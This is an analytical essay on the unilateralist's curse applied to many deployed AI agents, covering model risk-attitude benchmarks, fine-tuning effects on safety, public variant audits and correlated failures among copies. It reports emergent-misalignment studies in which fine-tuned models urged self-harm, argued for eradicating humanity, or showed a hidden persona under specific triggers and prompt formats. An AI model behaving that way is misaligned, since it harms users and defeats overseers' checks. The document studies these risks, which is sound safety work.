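When any one agent can act alone, the largest gap between an agent's estimate and its threshold determines whether anyone acts. If that gap is positive, the agent that has it will act, however cautious the others are. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too much action even when every agent means well and has the same threshold.

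In their model, each of N agents could carry out some initiative with true value V, which may be negative. No agent knows V. Each one sees V plus a random error of its own, and acts if the result is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, an agent correctly refrains with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

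1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single agent acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 49.9 percent with four agents (Bostrom and colleagues describe it as passing 50 percent), 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with twenty.

No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from it. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little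 harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse depends on the largest overestimate among the agents, so its size depends on how thick the tail of the error distribution is. Among a million agents with normal errors, there is a 64 percent chance that someone will carry out an initiative worth −4.75, but only a 0.1 percent chance for one worth −6. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, about a hundred agents would act on the initiative worth −6. N equals the number of agents only if their errors are independent, and copies of one variant may share a single estimate.

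Differences in willingness to gamble make the unilateralist's curse worse. If agents' thresholds for acting also vary, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of five agents acts on an initiative worth −1 rises from 58 to 75 percent.

The model also covers initiatives that need everyone's cooperation. Any one agent can block such an initiative, so the most pessimistic agent decides. With five agents and an initiative worth +1, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and members sometimes defend their vetoes as serving the common good.

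Any single deployer can likewise block a safety measure that works only if every deployer adopts it. But the power to block is useful when an initiative is bad. If all five agents had to approve an initiative worth −1, it would go ahead only once in 10,000 times.

### Cures that depend on cooperation

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

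The most direct remedy is for agents to share their evidence and reasoning, so that their independent errors largely cancel out. This is not always possible, because communication takes time and agents may not know who else is in a position to act. Sharing the information may also be the act in dispute, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone build a biological weapon. And people who have seen all the same evidence often still disagree.

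An agent that cannot talk to the others can still allow for its own position. Its choice makes a difference only if all the others refrain, so it should ask what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of all. Careful bidders do the same when they offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when V itself comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the errors do too. If all agents use the same threshold T, the best T maximises the average, over all possible values of V, of

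V × (1 − F(T − V)^N).

This is the initiative's value multiplied by the chance that someone carries it out. The best threshold is zero for a single agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The calculation assumes that each agent knows how many others there are, how V and the errors are distributed, and that everyone else uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often do this in practice.

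The remaining option is for agents to keep their own opinions but defer to a group or an institution when deciding whether to act. They might obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards action. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. Existing laws do not always help, because if agents in each country defer to their own country's law, the most permissive country decides for the world.

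The table applies these rules to four agents with normally distributed errors. The initiative is worth −1 in the first column of figures and +1 in the second.

| Rule that all four agents follow | Chance that the bad initiative goes ahead | Chance that the good one does |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
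| They average their estimates | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| At least three of the four must approve | 1.4% | 87.9% |

Each rule greatly reduces the danger but also blocks some good initiatives. The figures hold only if all four agents follow the rule. If one well-meaning agent ignores the threshold of 1 and acts on any positive estimate, the chance that the bad initiative goes ahead rises from 8.8 to 21 percent. If this agent's goals instead leave out a harm of 3 units, it sees an initiative worth −1 as worth +2 and acts 97.7 percent of the time, so the restraint of the other three hardly matters.

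The problem gets worse in a large population. If 99.9 percent of a million agents adopted the principle so strictly that they never acted, 1,000 agents would still act on their own estimates. Even if all 1,000 meant well, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one of them would carry out an initiative worth −3.

Bostrom and colleagues limit their principle to agents "acting out of concern for the common good". They also discuss whether it is fair to give a vote to all five nations that could each start a geoengineering project, when four agree to abide by the vote and the fifth is determined to go ahead whatever the result. For a single-trigger catastrophe, the more pressing problem is that the fifth nation will act anyway. Agents with misaligned goals and gamblers who know the odds pose the same problem, because neither group has a reason to adopt the principle.

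### The case for acting alone

Many unilateral actions have turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear missile warning to be false. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of the danger. The essay concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to its specific harms.

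Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is not at all clear that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. It also considers whether humanity's good record with science was luck. Many separate gambles could all have turned out well together if they were really one large bet on the benefits of innovation. If the good record was luck, people should now adopt the principle. But if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, and that conformity persists, removing only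 the curse could make things worse.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. Armstrong believes the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

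Armstrong points out that there is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on theories, and their estimates vary more. In the model, if the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five agents carries out an initiative worth −1 rises from 58 to 84 percent.

The historical objection is much weaker against a single-trigger catastrophe than against a general rule of conformity. Petrov held back, so his case supports letting many people block a catastrophe, not letting many people start one. History also cannot include an action that ended civilisation, since nobody would be left to record it. A good record among the actions humanity survived is therefore poor evidence about actions it might not survive. But the essay is probably right that well-meaning agents are not the main worry when the harm is obvious. The curse matters most for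 actions whose value is in real doubt.

### Measured differences between models

Few researchers have measured how much AI agents differ in any of the three sources of recklessness. Willingness to gamble is the easiest to test, and two studies from 2026 compare it across language models.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models from eight companies a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model switches at the gamble's expected value, and a cautious one at a lower amount.

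In the simplest version, the models chose between sums of money with no story attached. For a gamble between nothing and $400, with an expected value of $200, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about $190, as close to risk-neutral as the steps between the sure amounts allowed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at about $165, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at about $123, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 at about $65. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model, took even the lowest sure amount on offer, so it had no switching point to measure.

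The order changed when Mikaelson and colleagues used 21 scenarios on subjects such as tokens, medicine, investment and computing power. Opus 5 was now clearly the most cautious on average, and most of the others were close to neutral. Llama 4 Maverick, which was cautious about dollars, was slightly risk-seeking when it played for its own tokens, valuing a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens at 10.44. No model was clearly risk-seeking across the whole set, but because the order changes between tests, no single test can identify the most reckless model.

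One scenario shows how hard it is to separate willingness to gamble from goals. A model could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making either 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 turned it down. It wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that human oversight catches errors. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared only the averages. The test records Opus 5's answer as strong risk aversion, although its stated reason was about how much independence is worth. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each extra unit of a good.

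In six of seven model families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often than the older one did. If that trend continues, thresholds will cluster around zero. There would then be fewer models that gamble, but also fewer that leave a margin of safety for their own mistakes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve mostly older or smaller models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had a stated average return and standard deviation (how much the return varies), and the model had to answer immediately with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then fitted a coefficient for how heavily each model penalises risk. All twelve were risk-averse, but the coefficient varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B.

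For a portfolio that returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the fitted formula implies that Qwen3-8B would accept a standard deviation of 20 percent if the average return rose to about 6 percent. Ministral would accept it only if the average return rose to about 9 percent.

Both studies found real differences between models, but neither measured the tail of the distribution of willingness to gamble. Every gamble in the first study had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that safety researchers may care more about small chances of extreme outcomes. They also don't guarantee that a model's answers predict how it behaves as an agent. Buchanan and Foster tested only instant answers about portfolios. Both samples are also far too small to reliably include rare variants. If one variant in a thousand were dangerously willing to gamble, a random sample of twelve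 would include one about 1 percent of the time.

A model's default attitude to risk is also easy to change. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to lower its coefficient from 0.009 to a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001. On portfolios it had not seen in training, its coefficient was 0.000087. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be more cautious by having them imitate a written description of a risk-averse character. Google's Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

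## How fine-tuning and different deployers spread the distribution

Buchanan and Foster changed their model's attitude to risk on purpose. People who fine-tune a model for an ordinary job, such as giving medical advice or writing code, can also make it more or less reckless without meaning to.

One released model can become thousands of variants. After a developer publishes the weights, other people fine-tune them on their own data and publish the results, some of which are fine-tuned again. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing model weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private but lets customers fine-tune some of them through an online service. Deployers then add their own instructions, tools and permissions.

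If every fine-tuning run slightly weakens the original safety training, the whole distribution of recklessness moves up. If some runs make models safer and others make them more reckless, the average may stay the same while the spread widens. If nearly all runs have little effect on safety training but a few severely weaken it, the models from those few runs form a separate reckless subgroup. This last change is the hardest to notice because it can leave both the average and the spread almost unchanged.

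### One variant in a thousand

The earlier example had a normally distributed trait and a danger threshold of six standard deviations above the average. With a million independent variants in place of the agents, the expected number beyond the threshold is 0.001. Suppose fine-tuning moves one variant in 1,000 up by four standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The threshold is only two standard deviations above the average of these 1,000 variants, so about 2.3 percent of them exceed it. The expected number of dangerous variants rises to about 23, and there is almost certainly at least one.

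The mean of the whole population rises by only 0.004 standard deviations, and the standard deviation grows by 0.8 percent. An analyst who measured both exactly and assumed that the distribution was still normal would expect 0.0014 dangerous variants. Without a subgroup, fine-tuning would have to move every variant up by 1.9 standard deviations or increase the standard deviation by 47 percent to produce 23 dangerous variants.

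The result depends much more on how far the subgroup moves than on how large it is. If only one variant in 2,000 moved up by four standard deviations, the expected number would halve to about 11. If one in 1,000 moved up by two standard deviations instead of four, it would drop to about 0.03. (These are numbers of variants, and each variant may have many copies.)

The figures of one in 1,000 and four standard deviations are illustrative. Research gives some idea of how far fine-tuning can shift a model, but very little idea of how often shifts that large happen.

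### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on two popular collections of everyday questions and answers. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, even though the training data was harmless.

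The content of the data seemed to matter more than the process of training. Llama was much less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers than when they used people's answers to the same questions. Chance also affected the results. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix arbitrary details of training, and in the most extreme case a Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

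They also measured the toxicity of the models' answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning raised the mean, maximum and variance of toxicity for Mistral, so that some answers were highly toxic even though the average was fairly low. For Llama, the mean changed much less. This variance is among one model's answers, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning makes variants differ more from each other. It matters for the hazard of a single agent, which may take thousands of actions and could cause a catastrophe with just one of them.

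Fine-tuning can also damage a model's judgement. *SoK* (2025) reports that versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code with more security flaws after fine-tuning on text unrelated to code. The code worked as well as before or better, so a deployer who checked only whether it worked would have missed the flaws.

Two variants of a model that are equally willing to help with something dangerous can pose different risks, because one may give more useful answers. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), fine-tuning Llama models on either human-written or AI-written answers made them less safe, but the models trained on AI-written answers tended to produce better work.

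### An audit of public variants

Han and Takahashi tested variants that other people had published, rather than making their own as the researchers in these experiments did. They scored each variant's safety from 0 to 100, based on its responses to harmful requests. For Llama-3.2-1B, they compared eight variants with Meta's instruction-tuned release, which was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on average, ranging from 6.2 points above Meta's release to 17.5 below it.

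The model that scored 17.5 points worse was the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, so later fine-tuning did not cause its low score. The seven fine-tuned models lost 3.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, twice the average loss. Five lost between 1 and 6 points, and the worst lost 14.2.

Four fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.7 points better than the original on average, but one was 18.5 points better and another was 13.5 points worse. The one that improved most also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so some of its gain may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

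A variant's stated purpose was a poor guide to its safety. A Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data lost only 2.7 points, while a Qwen coding model lost 13.5.

The sample is small and far from random. Han and Takahashi filtered the derivatives by keyword, ranked them by how well their makers had documented them, and hand-picked a varied set that included some intentionally unsafe models. They warn that their averages describe the models in the study and do not estimate a rate for all public variants. The scores are also noisy. Three AI judges decided them by majority vote and were unanimous on only 22 percent of items.

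The audit is good evidence that public variants of one model can differ greatly in safety. The worst Llama fine-tune was more than three standard deviations from the average of the other six, the kind of gap used in the subgroup example. But six models are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and a hand-picked sample cannot show how common such variants are.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found striking evidence that a small amount of training can create a reckless variant. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour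 that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon found that the effect was not specific to code. They produced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it by rewarding incorrect responses in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of example answers.

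They explained it in terms of personas. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers can strengthen an unpleasant one, which then shows up in unrelated conversations. The team found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

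In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the farther the test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character.

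The disagreement matters for the tail. If fine-tuning brings out a general persona, the resulting variant may be reckless almost anywhere. If Li and colleagues are right, it is most reckless in situations that resemble its training data, so its hazard depends heavily on the work its deployer gives it. The correlation they found is strong evidence that distance from the training data matters, but the two accounts partly overlap, since a persona could also come out more strongly in familiar situations.

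Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, to exclude damage that any fine-tuning might do. Only two of the 12 models were significantly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more were with only one.

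The original experiment's best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20 percent, came from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Other data can have much larger effects. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, making 104 variants. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

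(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining distance to the worst possible rate that the model had covered. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Mistral AI's Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score, and the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture.

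The two studies' findings on model size can both be right. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have detected a change above 200 billion. Their results for insecure code also fit the first study, because models trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. Those models had still become more discriminatory, so a variant can change in ways the usual questions miss.

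The length of training also affects misalignment. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, but significant misalignment appeared only with further training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally grew as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely. Changing the pace of training did not produce a clearly safer model that had learned the data equally well.

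Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the top-rated ones caused some. A developer could therefore create a somewhat misaligned variant from data that looks respectable.

Chance alone can produce very different variants from the same data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 ten times on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with a much larger set of ordinary ones. During training, they added an instruction meant to stop the model from taking on the character. Nine of the ten models did not take it on under normal conditions. But when the researchers told those nine "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked for their names, some never answered "Hitler" and others did so 90 percent of the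 time. A deployer who tested one of these models could learn very little about the others.

This evidence makes a reckless subgroup plausible, but it does not establish how large or how reckless that subgroup is. Researchers built most of the training sets to cause misalignment, so the share of misaligned models in these studies can't be used to estimate the share among deployed variants. The tests also mostly scored written answers. A model that praises violence in conversation may be more likely to take a catastrophic action as an agent, but these experiments do not establish how much more likely.

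### When further training makes a variant safer

Further training can also move a variant back towards safety. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. Between 120 and 200 examples (the paper gives both figures) were enough to suppress the misalignment almost completely. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the original fault.

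Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such repairs are as easy as they look. They trained a Qwen model alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent quick repair disappeared, and harmful advice could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters, so their result does not refute the GPT-4o result, but it shows that an irrelevant feature of the data can make a repair look better than it is.

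Further training meant to repair a misaligned model may also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to answer in a format that resembled the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often. If the answers were independent, an agent that met 1,000 such requests would have a 98 percent chance of giving at least one misaligned answer.

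Han and Takahashi tried a repair that needs no further training. They identified a pattern of internal activity in the original model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and used it to make a small change to the weights that strengthens refusal. The same change can be applied to any variant of that model. It raised the average safety score of the eight Llama models by 8.5 points, which put them above Meta's own release, and the average of the four Qwen fine-tunes by 3.5 points.

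After the patch, three of the Llama fine-tunes did worse on an overall score that also counted cybersecurity risk, needless refusals and general ability. A larger Qwen model's fine-tunes gained 5.6 points for safety but lost 7.6 for refusing harmless requests. A patch could also raise average safety by improving most variants, yet leave the most reckless ones almost as dangerous as before.

### What deployers add

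A deployer can use instructions to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 80 percent ordinary conversations and 20 percent insecure code. With no special instructions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, the figure rose to 22.3 percent.

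In another of their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with an instruction meant to contain the damage. Telling these models to be honest or "maximally truth-seeking" led to misaligned answers, but telling the original model the same thing did not. Neither the variant nor the instruction looked dangerous alone. Two deployers who run this variant with different instructions may therefore end up with one harmless agent and one reckless one, and neither deployer would have an obvious reason to suspect the difference.

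Deployers also choose how a model generates its answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety can change when a deployer switches a model's reasoning mode on or off. Fraser and colleagues compared two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. The higher setting made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

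The effects of tools, permissions and supervision are easier to reason about than to measure. An agent that cannot send money cannot cause a catastrophe by sending it, however reckless the agent is. If a supervisor reviews every action and stops 99 percent of the catastrophic ones, the agent's hazard falls a hundredfold. In the earlier example, where hazard rises as e^(3x), this has the same effect as making the agent about 1.5 standard deviations less reckless.

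It also matters which deployers run which variants. Let x be the recklessness of the variant and y the looseness of the deployer's settings, both measured in standard deviations, and suppose that

hazard = h × e^(3x + 2y).

Each extra standard deviation of looseness then multiplies the hazard by about 7.4. The table gives the average hazard if both traits follow normal distributions and h is small enough that hazards near 1 are very rare. The numbers are illustrative.

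| How settings relate to variants | Average hazard, as a multiple of h |
|---|---|
| All deployers use the same average settings | 90 |
| Settings vary independently of the variant | 665 |
| Reckless variants tend to get looser settings (correlation 0.5) | 13,400 |
| Reckless variants tend to get tighter settings (correlation −0.5) | 33 |

An agent with an average variant and average settings has a hazard of h in every row. Independent variation between deployers still raises the average hazard more than sevenfold, and the average is another 20 times higher if the deployers who choose the boldest variants also supervise them least. If deployers supervise their most reckless variants most closely, the average is lower than if everyone used the same settings. They can do this only if they know which variants are reckless, and the audit suggests that they often can't tell from a variant's description.

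The effect of competition on these choices is conjecture. An agent that rarely stops to ask for approval finishes more work, so firms with looser settings might win customers from firms with tighter ones, whose rivals might then copy them. But customers leave a firm whose agent deletes their files, and lawsuits or insurance premiums could make careless settings expensive.

Suppose that looseness alone determines whether an agent is dangerous, with the threshold again at six standard deviations. If competition eliminates the more cautious half of deployers, the share of dangerous agents doubles, and the survivors' average looseness is 0.8 standard deviations above the original average. If new deployers then vary around that higher average as widely as the old ones did, the share rises to about 100 times its original level. If competition eliminated the bolder half instead, the share would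 fall almost 200-fold after new deployers arrived.

Competition can reward caution only when customers can see the harm that carelessness does. Deleted files and failed payments are common enough for customers to notice and punish. But a firm whose settings raise the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million per year would almost never lose business over it before the catastrophe happened, and until then it would keep any speed it had gained. Competition would therefore make catastrophe less likely mainly where the same carelessness also causes small accidents.

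## Copies, shared flaws and the number of independent agents

A careless deployer adds one more reckless agent to the population, but a flaw in a variant can affect every agent that runs it. A million agents running the same variant therefore count as fewer than a million independent draws from the distribution of recklessness, and the more the copies have in common, the fewer draws they count as.

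Organisations have practical reasons to run many copies of one model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that giving agents different models takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation, such as easier maintenance. But when agents share a model, one malicious prompt or unusual situation can make them all fail together, which the paper calls "monoculture collapse". In its example, a fraud detection system uses five agents fine-tuned from the same base model. When fraudsters find a wording that the base model misreads, all five miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This can happen even if the agents never influence each other.

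### What copies have in common

Copies have identical weights, so they have the same blind spots and the same misaligned goals, if training produced any. They differ in their instructions, tools, permissions and situations. Even two copies with the same instructions and the same input can act differently, because language models usually generate words partly at random.

Suppose that an agent's recklessness is v + w, where v is the average for its variant and w is the agent's own departure from that average. If the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. The share that comes from differences between variants is

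r = Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(w)).

The share of the variance in recklessness that comes from differences between variants, r, is also the correlation between two copies of a randomly chosen variant. If the variants' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 and copies vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.6, the total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and r is 0.64. A million copies of one variant amount to a single draw if r is 1, because they are all equally reckless. If r is 0, variants don't differ on average and every agent is a separate draw.

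*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) made a similar split of individual models' errors into bias and variance by giving each model the same task at least 30 times. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, which copies facing the same task would share. Variance is how much the model's answers scatter around that average from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same task.

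If catastrophic actions follow this pattern, agents will fail more independently of each other on long tasks than on short ones. For a given average hazard, this independence makes a catastrophe more likely, because a million copies come closer to being a million separate chances. Hägele and colleagues reduced the variance, but not the bias, by averaging several answers. Averaging does not help when each copy acts alone and nobody can undo what it does. Their tasks were quiz questions, coding problems and written questions about safety, so the evidence about catastrophes is indirect.

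### A million copies with one possible flaw

If a million copies of one variant have an average hazard of one in a million and are independent, the chance that at least one causes the catastrophe is 63 percent, as before.

Now suppose all of the hazard comes from a possible shared flaw, a defect common to many agents because they share weights, training or instructions. The variant has a 1 percent chance of having the flaw. If it does, every copy's hazard is one in 10,000. Otherwise every copy is harmless. The average hazard is 0.01 × 0.0001, which is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe is now only about 1 percent.

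The expected number of copies that act is one in both cases. When the copies are independent, the number is usually zero, one or two. With the possible flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that none act and a 1 percent chance that about 100 do. The catastrophe could be much harder to contain if that many copies act at once.

The copies in this example are statistically dependent only because we don't know whether the flaw exists, and would be independent if we did. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any pattern of dependence between models' right and wrong answers can be described this way, as independent behaviour given some hidden factor.

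Even a small amount of independent hazard would undo much of the fall from 63 to 1 percent. If a tenth of the average hazard comes from accidents that happen to each copy separately, and the rest comes from the possible flaw, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent. An analyst who relies on the 1 percent figure therefore has to show that almost none of the hazard is independent.

We can learn very little about the chance of a catastrophe from the average hazard alone. Suppose each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million hazard. If the copies always acted in unison, the chance of a catastrophe would also be one in a million. At the other extreme, a dispatcher might give a dangerous job to exactly one copy, chosen at random, and whichever copy got it would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would then be certain, even though each copy's hazard would still be one in a million.

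As in population C, a quiet first period would be reassuring only until the agents change. If a developer replaces the variant every month, and each release has an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw this serious, the risk of at least one such flaw over ten years is about 70 percent. That risk depends on the number of releases, and running twice as many copies would hardly change it. A flaw might also have no effect until the copies meet a rare input, so even a long quiet period could be weak evidence of safety.

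Dividing the agents among different model families can increase the risk. Suppose each family has an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, and a flaw again carries a hazard of one in 10,000 per copy. If the million agents are divided equally, the risk is 2 percent for two families, 9.6 percent for ten and 47 percent for a hundred.

This is compatible with the usual advice to avoid monocultures, which applies to a different problem. In the fraud example, one agent that notices the fraud is enough, so it helps if the agents have different blind spots. A single-trigger catastrophe is avoided only if every agent refrains, so for a given average hazard it helps if dangerous behaviour is concentrated in the same few possible worlds. Diversity is still useful for the systems that check agents' work, and for limiting how many agents fail at once.

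### Effective numbers for averages and for maxima

Statisticians have a standard way to express how many independent draws a correlated group is worth. If N scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

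If the correlation between agents, r, is 0.7, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A million agents are also equivalent to about 1.4, because the effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), can never exceed 1/r. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers.

It describes how well errors cancel in an average, so it can be badly wrong about the most reckless agent. The table shows this for a million copies of one variant. Recklessness is normally distributed with a total standard deviation of 1, and every pair of copies has the correlation shown. A copy is dangerous if it scores above 6.

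| Correlation between copies | Independent agents they are worth for an average | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Independent agents they are worth for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 in 23,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If the scores of a million copies of a variant have a correlation of 0.5, the copies are equivalent to two independent agents for estimating an average, but to 250,000 for calculating the chance that at least one is dangerous. The most reckless copy typically scores about 3.4 above the variant's average, so an average of only about 2.6 is typically enough for some copy to pass the danger threshold of six.

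The table also shows why copies whose ordinary scores are moderately correlated may rarely have extreme scores together. With a correlation of 0.5, if one copy scores above one standard deviation, another has a 39 percent chance of doing the same. If one scores above six standard deviations, the chance is only about one in 2,500. That is far higher than the one-in-a-billion chance for an independent agent, but the two copies will still almost never be dangerous together.

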